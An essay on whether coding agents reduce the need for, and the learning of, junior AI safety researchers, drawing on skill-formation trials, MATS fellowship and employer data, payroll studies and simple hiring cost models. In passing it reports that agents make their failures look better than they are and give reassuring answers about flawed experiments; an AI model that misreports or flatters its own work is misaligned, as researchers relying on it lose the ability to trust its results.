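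Four things complicate the idea that attention is the limit. The first is that a good metric can replace much of the human checking. In *I Stopped Coding for 11 Weeks*, darragh describes a Kaggle machine-learning contest to translate ancient Akkadian tablets. darragh wrote no code, sent about 10,000 messages to an agent that produced 267,000, and came third out of 3,000 with a teammate. The contest scored every entry, so bad ideas showed up as bad results. Similarly, a fellow training a known failure out of a model could supervise far more agents than one studying an open question about emergent misalignment.

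Experience also changes how much attention each experiment needs. The software writer Gergely Orosz, quoted by Willison (2025), thinks working with several agents comes naturally to senior engineers, who are used to overseeing parallel work in short bursts. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and found that people with more expertise in the subject got more work out of each instruction. In the example above, a mentor who could specify, check and interpret each experiment in half the time would complete 12 checked experiments in the same 48 hours instead of six. A fellow's limit should also rise during a programme as they gain experience.

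Some projects run into other limits first. A fellow doing reinforcement learning can run out of money well before running out of attention, and one working inside a company's training system may still spend most of their time getting the code to run. Attention is most likely to be the limit on projects with short, cheap runs, a small codebase and no trustworthy score. Many fellowship projects fit this description, including the medical-advice one.

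Mentors and other fellows also catch errors. The MATS fellow and his teammate had just under an hour with their mentors every Thursday to present the week's experiments, and he sometimes learned there that he had spent a full day on something that could never have worked. An agent can't easily catch that kind of mistake, because the code runs and the data may be fine, but the experiment doesn't answer the question. He also avoided two dead ends because other fellows told him over dinner that someone was already working on the same ideas. His team spent about five of its twelve weeks on small exploratory tests before choosing a project, while most teams spend two weeks at most. Agents make that kind of exploration faster, but the mentors still had only one meeting a week to judge the results.

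## Do juniors still learn research if agents write the code?

To catch an agent's mistakes, a junior has to know what a broken experiment looks like, and juniors used to learn that by writing experiments and breaking them. If an agent writes the experiments, a fellow might finish a programme with a better paper than earlier fellows had but understand less about why its results should be believed.

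Several trials have tested a limited version of this worry with professional programmers and students, but none followed junior safety researchers through a project. Interviews with junior software developers come closer to a fellow's situation, but they record only what the developers think is happening to them.

### A quiz on code written minutes earlier

The most direct evidence comes from *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026). Shen did the work on the fellowship programme at Anthropic, which sells coding agents, so any bias would probably favour AI.

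The study's participants were 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library for asynchronous programming (writing programs that do other work while they wait for something, such as data from a server). They had up to 35 minutes for two small tasks, such as writing a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run. A random half had a chat assistant, GPT-4o, which could see their code and would write the whole solution if asked. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI on debugging, reading code and the ideas behind Trio.

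According to Anthropic's summary of the trial, people who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the others averaged 67%. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. If scores follow a bell curve, an average member of the AI group would have scored higher than only about 23% of the people who worked without AI. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

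The gap was widest on debugging. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone. A fellow also needs this skill when an evaluation program loads the wrong model without raising an error. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience Between Developing Software With and Without AI*, a 2026 paper, found that engineers reported using a debugger less and breaking problems into parts less when they worked with AI.

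The trial is weaker evidence about beginners than it seems. Anthropic calls the sample mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years, and only four had three years or less. They were new to Trio but already knew how to program. Shen and Tamkin also gave the quiz straight after the tasks, so they can't tell whether the gap lasts. And the participants received a flat fee and instructions to work as fast as possible, so they had less reason to understand the code than a fellow who has to work with the same code for ten weeks.

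The finding that AI saved almost no time also deserves some doubt. In the last pilot, with 20 people, the AI group was clearly faster but did worse on the quiz. The group without AI had lost time to Python syntax that had nothing to do with Trio, so Shen and Tamkin added syntax hints for the main trial. That was sensible for a study of learning Trio, but it removed one of the problems AI is best at solving.

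### Half the group paid the whole price

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had used the assistant.

| How they used it | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
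| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed everything over | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Kept asking AI to fix or check the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, roughly what people scored without AI. The 12 in the bottom three averaged about 33%, so on these numbers AI greatly lowered scores for only half the group.

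We can't conclude from this that a junior just has to ask for explanations. Participants chose their own way of working, so those who asked about concepts may have been the ones who would have learned Trio anyway. The groups are also tiny, and the 86% score comes from only two people.

A better test randomly assigns how people use AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes one with about a thousand high-school maths students. Compared with having no tutor, an ordinary GPT-4 tutor raised scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered scores on a later exam without AI by 17%. A version that gave hints instead of solutions raised practice scores even more, with no detectable drop in exam scores. So the tool's design can affect learning, at least for teenagers studying maths.

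### Does the loss show up elsewhere?

Shen and Tamkin tested a chat assistant and guessed that agents would do more harm, because people spend less time thinking about what to ask with them. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested an agent in *(Im)Paired Programming*, where 54 computer science students built a website for a variant of tic-tac-toe. Some used an agent that edited their files. The others used a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt everything themselves.

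The agent users built better websites in less time but did much worse on 12 questions about their own code. Everyone then had to add features, such as a reset button, with only the chatbot to help. The agent users did slightly better at this, but only because they started from better code. They did worse once the researchers adjusted for that.

This study points the same way, though it isn't an exact replication, since the students already knew some web programming and the questions were about their own code, not a new library. Students with more background knowledge built better websites if they used a chatbot but not if they used an agent, though background still predicted how well the agent users understood their websites. That should bother mentors, because a mentor who sees only the finished plot may be unable to tell which fellow understands how it was made.

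The students who accepted the agent's changes one file at a time understood their code better than those who accepted changes automatically (78% against 62%). They also had somewhat stronger backgrounds, but were still below the chatbot users' average.

Results from other trials differ. Among those Fan reviews, one with 211 people found that access to an assistant raised their later scores without it by 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to about the 61st percentile of people who hadn't used it. Most of the gain remained a week later, mainly among people who had used the assistant to explain concepts. A set of trials with 1,222 participants found a loss of about 0.42 standard deviations, concentrated among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. Fan concludes that nobody can yet say whether AI is eroding skills across the population, because the trials are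 small and specific, and the companies with data on millions of users don't record what those users can do unaided.

In all of these settings, which are very different from a fellowship, people who hand over the thinking tend to learn less. It is much less clear whether handing over only the coding has the same effect, because a researcher who specifies an experiment carefully and questions the result may still be doing most of the thinking.

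### Thirteen juniors in Brazil

Bastos and Ribeiro (2026), in *Verification-Conditioned Use*, interviewed 13 interns and junior developers at Brazilian companies, none with more than about two years in the job. Most described the rule the title names, which was to use AI only where they could check its work. One junior engineer said she never gave AI a task she had not done before, because she wouldn't know whether the result was right.

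One interviewee broke the rule by letting AI write business logic he didn't understand for a financial product. The client noticed the mistake, and the team had to undo the release. Research often has no client to notice a mistake, so it may reach the paper.

Most of the 13 people thought they were learning less deeply. They used to remember answers because they had worked hard to find them. Nearly all said that AI makes people dependent, and nearly all said it hadn't happened to them. This is a good reason not to rely on people's accounts of their own dependence, including the claim that they check everything.

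Bastos and Ribeiro describe a formative paradox in which employers increasingly want juniors who can judge code, while AI takes away the practice through which juniors learned to judge it. Their interviews can't show that this is happening, because the sample came largely through personal contacts, one person did the analysis, and several interviewees blamed a weak job market more than AI for how hard it had become to get hired.

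The finding that carries over best to fellowships is that, in 12 of the 13 interviews, juniors had stopped asking senior colleagues "how do I do this?" and now asked whether their work fitted the company's rules or the system's design. This saves the seniors time and improves the conversation, but the old questions also showed them what the junior didn't know. A fellow who would once have asked why a fine-tuning run wasn't learning anything might now arrive at the weekly meeting with a clean plot and the same gap in understanding. Bastos and Ribeiro suggest that mentors start asking about the basics themselves.

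Developers in another small 2026 study, *A Preliminary Study on the Impact of AI in the Creativity and Collaboration in Software Teams*, reported gains in speed and independence but also said mentoring had suffered. Some Anthropic staff reported the same problem with mentoring in the company's 2025 survey of 132 engineers and researchers. They described asking Claude things they once asked colleagues, and some worried about losing the coding skills they needed to supervise it. Most of them already had those skills, but a fellow may never acquire them.

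In the same survey, staff reported that they wouldn't otherwise have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work. A junior might get more from this extra work than an experienced engineer would, because even an unneeded quick experiment is a chance to guess the result and then see how wrong the guess was.

### BlueDot's case for letting AI write all of it

BlueDot, which runs introductory courses in AI safety, tells participants in 30-hour research projects to have AI write all their code. It argues roughly that 30 hours is too short to learn both engineering and research, so they should pick research. Research taste grows through many rounds of choosing an experiment, guessing the result and being surprised, and someone who spends most of the 30 hours debugging gets very few rounds. Participants who code less also have more time to write up the project, which gets them their next opportunity.

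The arithmetic supports BlueDot's position. In the earlier example of a fellow with 48 hours a week for experiments, an agent raised the number of properly checked experiments from two a week to six. Over ten weeks, that gives the fellow sixty chances to be surprised by a result instead of twenty.

The objection is that a surprising result only teaches something if it is real. Suppose a model trained on bad medical advice doesn't start lying about other subjects. A researcher who has built such a dataset by hand will probably suspect the dataset first, while one who hasn't may draw a false conclusion about language models. Running sixty experiments gives the second researcher more chances to make this mistake.

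BlueDot anticipates this worry and recommends asking the same model to summarize the code, then questioning it until you are confident that the code does what you intended. This is worth doing, but that confidence is a poor reason to stop checking, because the model can't report a flaw it hasn't detected.

Suppose that 30% of agent-written experiments contain a serious flaw, and that questioning the agent reveals it 60% of the time. If the agent gives reassuring answers, there is still about a 15% chance that the experiment is flawed. More questions won't lower that chance much, because an agent that missed the flaw once will probably miss it again, but they will make the participant more confident. A known-answer control, such as running the evaluation on a model trained to lie, doesn't depend on what the agent noticed. If the control catches 90% of the remaining flaws, an experiment that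 passes it has less than a 2% chance of being flawed.

The trials give BlueDot's method mixed support too. It resembles how the two best scorers in Shen and Tamkin's trial worked, getting the code first and asking about it afterwards, but also how the four worst scorers worked, repeatedly asking the AI whether the code was right. The difference seems to be whether someone asks to understand the code or to be reassured about it, and a tired beginner in hour 26 could easily slide from the first to the second. In Balepur and colleagues' study, the six students who asked the agent to explain the project understood their code no better than the rest, but some may have asked before there was much to explain.

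BlueDot's advice is still mostly right for a 30-hour project, because code that beginners write by hand has bugs too and very little depends on the result. BlueDot also says there is a time and place for writing everything yourself. Its advice would be better if it replaced "until you are confident" with one check that doesn't depend on trusting the model. The habit is riskier if people carry it into a fellowship, where other researchers may build on the result.

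### Nanda's order of learning

In September 2025, Neel Nanda, who mentors MATS fellows in interpretability, recommended a longer route for beginners. He warned that the parts of his advice about AI tools would go out of date quickly.

The learner goes through three stages. The first covers the basics and lasts a month at most. The learner builds a small transformer (the type of network behind most language models) from scratch and learns a few core techniques well enough to code them on a small model. The second is two to four weeks of throwaway projects that take one to five days each, with at least an hour after each project spent reviewing what went wrong. In the third, the learner works in sprints of one to two weeks and drops the project after each sprint unless it looks really promising.

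Nanda orders skills by how quickly a learner finds out whether they got something right. A bug shows up in minutes, but it might take months to learn that a research question was badly chosen. So he tells beginners not to worry about research taste at first, and to borrow a mentor's or extend a published paper. By contrast, BlueDot picks taste as the one thing to train in 30 hours.

The two disagree less than that suggests. Thirty hours is about the length of one of Nanda's throwaway projects, and by that stage he also wants people to use AI heavily for code. He thinks anyone who doesn't is making a mistake, and he credits better models with much of his MATS fellows' improvement between late 2024 and 2025. The main difference is the month beforehand, when Nanda's beginners program the core techniques themselves before handing them over to AI. The Brazilian juniors came up with a similar rule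 for themselves.

During that month, he uses AI mostly as a tutor. The learner loads a paper into a model and asks it questions, or explains a technique in their own words and asks what they got wrong. Since models tend to flatter, he suggests telling the model that someone else wrote the explanation. He also warns that feeling convinced of a result doesn't make it true, and that new researchers often become confident in their ideas well before they can spot the bad ones. BlueDot's stopping rule relies on this feeling of being convinced.

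For the transformer exercise, Nanda sends people to ARENA, a coding course for people entering safety research, so the from-scratch approach was still recommended at least a few months after coding agents arrived. But an agent can now complete an exercise like that in minutes, and the learner may not notice how little they took in. Shen and Tamkin ran into a similar problem in their first pilot, when 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway.

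Courses can keep the same exercises but change the tool. Claude Code has a learning mode and ChatGPT a study mode, both meant to help people understand rather than just give them answers. The maths trial gives some reason to think hints work better than solutions, but learners can switch these modes off. Courses could also add exercises where learners have to find a flaw planted in a plausible experiment written by an agent, which would give them practice in the skill that suffered most in Shen and Tamkin's trial.

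### Where will the next supervisors come from?

Today's senior researchers were juniors not long ago, so if juniors stop learning to judge experiments, or teams stop taking juniors, the field will later have fewer people able to supervise research, whether people or AI do the work. Fan cites several economics papers that model the same problem in ordinary workplaces, where automating entry-level tasks removes the way juniors pick up know-how that can't be written down.

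If fewer juniors learn enough to supervise, the shortage of seniors appears only years later. Suppose the field has 100 seniors, a tenth leave each year, and a junior takes four years to replace one. If the number of juniors who learn enough to supervise is halved, the field still has 100 seniors four years later. After that, only five new seniors arrive each year instead of ten, and nine years after the change about 80 are left. Training more juniors at that point would take another four years to help.

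Individual teams have little reason to prevent a shortage of experienced researchers. Giving experiments to agents saves a team time now, while the whole field shares the later shortage. If the team trains a junior instead, that person may leave for a better-paid job. Fellowships partly address this because their funders care about the whole field, but fellows can still finish with good papers and poor judgement.

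One reply is that people can learn taste directly. Few programmers can read the machine code their programs compile to, and this hasn't made software much worse. A junior could study why good papers chose the experiments they did, repeat a mentor's reasoning back to them for correction (one of Nanda's exercises), and write down a prediction before every run. Agents make far more of that practice possible.

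I find the comparison with machine code less reassuring than it sounds. Programmers can ignore machine code because compilers, which produce it, almost never make mistakes and don't hide their failures. Agents make mistakes and make their failures look better than they are. Either agents have to become much more trustworthy, or juniors have to learn checks that work without reading the code, such as known-answer controls. Juniors can already learn such checks, but choosing the right control requires knowing what could go wrong, and it isn't obvious that people can learn that without making a fair number of the mistakes themselves.

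Another reply is that timelines are too short for any of this to matter. If AI systems can supervise research better than people within five years, a shortage of human supervisors in nine years would matter little, and the field should get as many useful experiments as it can out of everyone now. Someone confident of very short timelines should mostly accept this argument, but someone who thinks that future is 70% likely still has to worry about a shortage in the other 30% of cases.

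Short timelines also don't remove the need for judgement over the next few years. Today's fellows could be supervising within two or three years, perhaps when agents are doing most of the experiments and companies are deciding how far to trust the results. If agents multiply a person's judgement, a little more of it would be most valuable then.

Keeping some of the practice also takes little time. In the earlier example, coding one experiment by hand took 16 hours, or about two days. A fellow who does this once, near the start of a ten-week programme, spends around 4% of the programme on it.

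## What has happened to the hiring of juniors in AI safety?

AI safety fellowships are still adding places, but the organisations that hire their graduates told MATS in late 2025 that they expect to want less junior execution work within a few years. Most of the direct evidence comes from MATS, which interviews employers and publishes figures about its own fellows. The best data on young workers in general come from American payrolls, which include far too few safety researchers to reveal trends in their hiring.

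### What employers expected in late 2025

In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders to update MATS's 2024 report on what safety teams need. He did all the interviews and the analysis alone. MATS used its own knowledge of the field to choose the organisations, which included AI companies, non-profits, think tanks, funders and government bodies. The typical interviewee led a team or had founded the organisation. MATS describes the report as "a synthesis of interview impressions, not a quantitative study". The report doesn't give the number of technical organisations behind its claims about what a majority of them expect, but the number must be below 23 because some of the interviews were about governance.

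The main complaint was a shortage of supervisors, which Kidd also describes. Because of it, even organisations with money avoid hiring people who need training. They look for candidates who can work almost unsupervised, and they trust a recommendation from a respected colleague who has worked with the candidate more than interviews or publications. A few large organisations had room for more people but could not hire them because of internal limits on headcount.

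The big AI companies have two kinds of safety job. Researchers test new ideas, and other staff build the successful ones into products without making the model worse at anything else. The second job requires years of software experience, and the companies mostly fill it with engineers they already employ, so fellows compete mainly for the research posts.

Technical teams still wanted Iterators most. But the organisations expected to need less junior execution work within two to five years (between late 2027 and late 2030). Most technical organisations also expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as agents take over the daily running of experiments. MATS found growing demand for Amplifiers too, especially in governance.

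In the Cognitive Revolution interview a few weeks later, Ryan Kidd, who helped guide the report, instead forecast that Amplifiers would probably become the most sought-after type. Kidd and the employers agree that agents will take over much of the technical work, but Kidd thinks the next shortage will be of people who can manage both people and AI systems, while the employers think it will be of new research agendas. Kidd's forecast seems more likely to show up in job adverts. A field short of supervisors has reason to hire them, whereas Kidd says that organisations rarely hire Connectors, because anyone good at creating agendas usually leads a team already.

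One reader of the report raised a similar worry about whether jobs for Connectors and Amplifiers would appear, and asked how well the 2024 report had held up. MATS replied that it had not formally checked, but its impression was that the three types still described the field well, and that the AI companies still wanted Iterators but increasingly looked for ones with extreme research taste. The 2024 finding about Iterators has therefore held up for a year and a half, but only as an account of what employers say they want, since neither report counted whom they hired.

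The forecast's timing may also be out of date. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which more than doubled its predecessor's time horizon, after the interviews had finished. An employer who guessed "two to five years" in November 2025 might give a shorter answer now.

### Fellowships are offering more places

MATS received 2,203 applications for its summer 2026 programme and made 126 offers (5.7%), according to its *How many applicants made it to each stage?*. Kidd had put the previous programme's rate at 4% or 5% of first-stage applicants. MATS changed its selection process in between, so the rates aren't strictly comparable, but there is no sign that it has become harder to get in.

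| Track | Applied | Received an offer | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 1,683 | 107 | 6.4% |
| Theory | 687 | 36 | 5.2% |
| Policy and strategy | 445 | 17 | 3.8% |
| Technical governance | 373 | 20 | 5.4% |
| Compute infrastructure | 277 | 6 | 2.2% |

Applicants could choose several tracks, so the columns add up to more than the totals. Of the 126 people with offers, 107 had chosen the empirical track, where most of the execution work is. If mentors had decided that agents could replace empirical fellows, that track should have shrunk first.

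The number of places is also growing. MATS moved from two programmes a year to three in 2026, and each takes about 120 fellows, so a full year would bring in roughly 360 people instead of 240. MATS has also raised fellows' pay, from $5,000 a month in autumn 2026 to $6,400 a month for the programme that starts in January 2027. The autumn programme added a track for founders and "field-builders", who set up organisations and programmes for other researchers. That fits the forecasts about Connectors and Amplifiers, but MATS kept its empirical track.

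Mentors don't seem to think less of their fellows either. In an analysis by MATS (2026), mentors' average rating of fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 across the four cohorts before summer 2026, while agents went from a novelty to the normal way of writing code. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because mentors probably compare fellows with each other rather than with agents, and mentors who now prefer agents may have stopped mentoring and so given no rating.

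Kidd named several programmes besides MATS, including Pivotal, ERA, SPAR and Astra, which he thought had recently restarted. He gave no figures for their growth, but he believed Anthropic's fellowship accepted about 2% of applicants.

More fellowship places also don't mean that employers want more juniors, because donors pay for most of the places and MATS exists to train people. Kidd cited an estimate by Stephen McAleese that the AI safety field grows by about 25% a year, while applications to MATS grow by 40% to 70%. At those rates, over three years the field would roughly double and applications would increase about three- to fivefold. Newcomers would find it much harder to get a job even without coding agents.

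### Do fellows still get jobs afterwards?

MATS most often quotes the figure that 80% of its alumni work in AI safety. In May 2026, it said more exactly that 80% of the alumni who finished before 2025 work in AI safety or security. They all finished before Claude Code came out, so the figure is good evidence that fellowships led to jobs in the past, but it can't show whether agents have changed that. Kidd's version also counted some people who live on research grants and have no employer.

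An alumni survey from the third quarter of 2025 does include later fellows, but MATS warns that the 123 people who chose to respond were probably the more successful ones. The categories also overlap so much that they are hard to interpret. Of the 18 alumni from the latest cohort, 94% are counted as working at a safety organisation and 100% as working at a leading AI company. The alumni's answers about how MATS had helped them are more useful. Better research or technical skills were named by 32 people, a stronger CV by 30, professional contacts by 24 and a mentor's reference by 21. The last three are about being known and trusted, which is what employers said they looked for.

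Job data for the newest fellows won't be available for a while, because Kidd said that about three quarters of fellows stay on for an extension, which MATS says lasts six to 12 months. Someone who finished the main programme in March 2026 could still be on an extension in early 2027. Most fellows who did their projects with the agents of 2026 therefore haven't yet looked for a permanent job.

Kidd said that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling each year and that FAR AI, a non-profit, was doubling, but he didn't say how many of the new staff were juniors. The most direct evidence would be a yearly count of safety organisations' adverts for jobs that require little experience, which neither Kidd nor MATS provides.

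### Young workers in exposed jobs

There is little direct evidence on junior hiring in AI safety, but economists have studied the wider job market. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP that cover 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could help with, split them into five equal groups, and tracked employment from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026.

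Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as it did elsewhere. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The decline came mostly from employers hiring fewer young people rather than firing them.

The decline was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment held steady or rose where they mostly use it to help with their own work. This fits the distinction between displacement and enlargement, but the comparison is between whole occupations, and a safety fellow uses AI in both ways on the same day.

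Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of young workers grew about 18 percentage points less in the group of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed group, but they don't claim that AI caused the gap. It halved to about 9 points when they compared occupations with similar shares of college graduates. When they also accounted for remote work and interest rates, it was 8 points, small enough to be chance. Education could explain the gap instead of AI, or AI could be affecting graduates' jobs more because language models are particularly good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach. The gap is also larger among ADP's clients than in national surveys.

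*You're (not) Hired*, a US Census Bureau working paper, found a similar pattern in government records. Employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% in the combinations of industry and state most exposed to AI over the ten quarters after ChatGPT came out, mainly because of fewer hires. The paper describes the drop in hiring as immediate, which is suspiciously quick because few firms could have reorganised junior work around a chatbot within weeks.

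*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no spike in recent graduates' unemployment in June, July and August 2026. The rate for graduates aged 22 to 25 was 7.3%, according to the Greek news site Reporter.gr (*Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη «σκοτώνει» θέσεις εργασίας για τους αποφοίτους πανεπιστημίων;*), compared with 6.3% to 7.8% in earlier summers since 2022, according to TechRadar (*New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect*). Graduates' unemployment also didn't rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or young people without degrees.

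Both studies could be right, because they measure different things. A graduate who wanted a programming job but took a shop job instead counts as employed in Fairlie and Wu's data, but is missing from the exposed occupations in the payroll data. Someone who wanted to work in AI safety but went back to an ordinary software job would be just as hard to identify in MATS's figures.

### What managers say they would replace

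Software is the industry closest to safety research. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) cites a study by Westby and colleagues, which found that junior software vacancies fell relative to senior ones after ChatGPT's release. The remaining junior adverts asked for more experience, problem-solving and communication. Rost and Stephany call this "seniorisation", and it resembles the AI companies' wish for Iterators with extreme research taste.

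Their own study was an experiment with managers at 1,435 German firms in the summer of 2026. Every manager imagined that the firm had a lasting need for more entry-level work. For a random half, the work was standardised and clearly structured. For the others, it required professional judgement, knowledge of the context and independent problem-solving. Managers in the second group were 0.54 points less willing, on a five-point scale, to use AI instead of hiring someone.

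The managers also expected AI to reduce their hiring of both entry-level and experienced staff over the next two years, with a larger reduction for entry-level staff. Rost and Stephany had predicted that managers would expect to increase their hiring of experienced staff. These are intentions reported in a questionnaire, and German manufacturers and tax advisers are very different from a safety team. Still, the experiment suggests that managers care about a junior's tasks as well as their level of experience. The execution work that agents leave to a fellow, such as building a sound dataset and noticing odd outputs, is closer to the second kind of work.

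### Was it remote work?

In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue that economists have blamed AI too quickly. They studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job adverts in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. In all four countries, juniors' share of new hires fell to roughly 8 to 11 percentage points below its 2019 level, according to Fortune (2026).

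The jobs most exposed to AI are mostly jobs that people can do from home, so the effects of AI and remote work are hard to separate. Across occupations, rankings by the two factors have a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean identical rankings. When Lambert and Schindler tested each factor alone, either one predicted a fall of around five percentage points in juniors' share of new hires by 2025 in occupations one standard deviation above average exposure, relative to those one below. When they included both, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and often became undetectable.

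Remote work could plausibly have reduced junior hiring, since it makes juniors harder to supervise and slows their learning. The timing also fits, because junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT came out, according to the Harvard economist David Deming in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026).

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this explanation using Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work, and their gap between the most and least exposed occupations shrank only from 18 points to 15. The two studies disagree partly because Brynjolfsson and colleagues track the number of young people in a job, while Lambert and Schindler track the share of new hires who are junior. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' payroll data also run half a year longer. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* suggests that both causes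 matter, because remote work split office jobs into separate, written-down tasks that AI could later take over.

Neither study provides much evidence about the effect of coding agents. Lambert and Schindler's data end in 2025, when agents had only just begun to spread. In the payroll data, the gap for young workers was already 15% in July 2025 and reached 19% in June 2026. So at most about a fifth of the gap appeared during the year coding agents became common, and that increase covers every exposed occupation, including customer service. Something else reduced junior hiring before then, perhaps chatbots, remote work or higher interest rates.

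### How much of this applies to a safety team?

The biggest difference between AI safety and the firms in the ADP sample is growth. Total employment at those firms rose by about 6% in three and a half years, while a field growing by 25% a year would more than double in that time. If such a field had 1,000 people, 300 of them juniors, it would have 1,250 people a year later, and juniors' share could fall from 30% to 24% without any loss of junior jobs. Displacement in AI safety would probably first appear as slower growth in junior jobs, which is easy to miss.

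The remote-work explanation fits fellowships poorly. MATS prefers its fellows to work in person in Berkeley or London and allows remote participation only as an exception.

Donors fund fellowships to train people, which protects junior places from some of the pressure in the ordinary job market but also leaves them dependent on a few funders. If those funders became convinced that agents had made junior researchers unnecessary, places could disappear much faster than they would across thousands of separate firms.

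The big AI companies are a partial exception, because they pay their safety teams with company money and hire from the same pool as the rest of the software industry. If the pattern in the payroll data reaches safety research, it will probably appear at these companies first.

### Scarce supervisors or better agents?

Employers' high standards don't by themselves show that agents have displaced juniors, because a shortage of supervisors could also explain them. Anthropic's interpretability team already called managers its most important hire in April 2024, ten months before the Claude Code preview. But the two causes are hard to separate, because a shortage of supervisors also makes agents more attractive.

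Lambert and Schindler's model of junior hiring, which they built to explain remote work, makes the connection clearer. In the model, a firm gains from employing another junior when

ηF_j − φF_s − w_J + λV_S > 0

The first term is the value of the junior's work, where η is the amount of useful work and F_j is the value of each unit. The second is the cost of supervision, where φ is the fraction of a senior's time that the junior takes up and F_s is the value of that time. The third is the junior's pay, w_J. The last is the prospect of gaining a senior, which is the rate at which juniors become seniors (λ) times the value of a senior to the firm (V_S). Remote work raises φ and lowers λ.

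Agents can change every term except pay. They lower the first term if they do the junior's work, and raise it if the junior uses them to do more. They may also lower λ if juniors learn less when agents write the code. The figures in the following example are invented and are in thousands of dollars a year.

| | Before agents | Agents do a third of the junior's work | The same, but a fellowship pays the junior |
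|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the junior's work | 120 | 80 | 80 |
| Supervision | −60 | −60 | −60 |
| Pay | −80 | −80 | 0 |
| Prospect of gaining a senior | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Total | 30 | −10 | 20 |

The last column leaves out the chance that the team gains a senior researcher, because the fellow may go to work for someone else. The mentor's team still comes out ahead, though it would lose money by employing the same person. This could explain why fellowships keep growing while their graduates find it harder to get hired, and it means a rising number of fellows is weak evidence against displacement.

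Agents could also reduce junior hiring without doing any of a junior's work. If they made a senior's time 50% more valuable, the time spent on supervision in the first column would be worth 90 instead of 60, and the total would drop from 30 to zero. The prospect of gaining another senior would also become more valuable, offsetting some of the loss, but only for a team willing to wait years.

Teams that gain a senior researcher are the best place to see whether limited supervision or displacement by agents matters more. If supervision was the limit, the new senior will take on juniors, and if agents have displaced juniors, the senior will run agents instead. Dimitris Papailiopoulos already uses agents for the quick tests he once gave to students. On the other hand, MATS mentors ranked 189 applicants for summer 2026, and 63 of them ended up on a waiting list. Mentors may have had doubts about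 the applicants they ranked low, but the waiting list probably also means that some mentors would take another junior if they had the time.

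## Should safety teams and fellowships take fewer juniors, or choose and train them differently?

A mentor deciding whether to take on a junior compares two ways of getting the same work done, and agents have made both take less time. Suppose, using invented numbers, that finishing a research task is worth 100 to a team, an hour of a senior's time is worth 2, and a week of a junior's time is worth 5.

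Before agents, a junior needed six weeks and 24 hours of a senior's time to do the task. That cost 78 and left the team with a net gain of 22. The senior could have done the task alone in 150 hours, but that would have cost 300, for a net loss of 200. The team's choice was therefore between using a junior and leaving the task undone.

With agents, the senior can do the task alone in 20 hours, and the team gains 60. A junior with agents needs two weeks and 8 senior hours, and the team gains 74. But the senior may not trust the junior's result and may recheck it, which reduces the gain by 2 for each hour spent. The junior is the better choice only if rechecking takes less than 7 hours.

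| | Junior weeks | Senior hours | Net value | Value per senior hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents, with a junior | 6 | 24 | 22 | 2.9 |
| Before agents, senior alone | 0 | 150 | −200 | 0.7 |
| With agents, senior alone | 0 | 20 | 60 | 5.0 |
| With agents and a junior, no rechecking | 2 | 8 | 74 | 11.3 |
| With agents and a junior, 4 hours' rechecking | 2 | 12 | 66 | 7.5 |
| With agents and a junior, 8 hours' rechecking | 2 | 16 | 58 | 5.6 |

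The last column shows the value of the task minus the junior's pay, divided by the senior's hours. It is the better guide for a team that has money but too few seniors, which is how many safety employers describe themselves. Using the junior scores higher on this measure when 90/(8 + r) is more than 100/20, which means when r is under 10. With eight hours of rechecking, using the junior costs more but still produces more value per senior hour.

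The two limits differ only in the value assumed for a senior hour. The junior costs 10 and saves the senior 12 − r hours, so the team should use the junior if those hours are worth more than 10. The junior has to save more than five hours if a senior hour is worth 2, but only more than two hours if it is worth 5, which is what a senior can produce by running agents alone. If a fellowship pays the junior, any saving is enough.

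The comparison also shows how a junior can become more productive and easier to do without at the same time. Suppose rechecking takes four hours. In six weeks, a junior used to finish one task, for a gain of 22 to the team. With agents, the junior finishes three, for a gain of 198, nine times as much. Without the junior, the team used to lose the whole 22. Now it loses only 18, because the senior can do the same three tasks alone for a gain of 180. That takes 60 hours of the senior's time instead of 36, so it doesn't help a team whose seniors are fully booked. If rechecking took two hours, the team would lose 30 without the junior, who would then be harder to do without than before.

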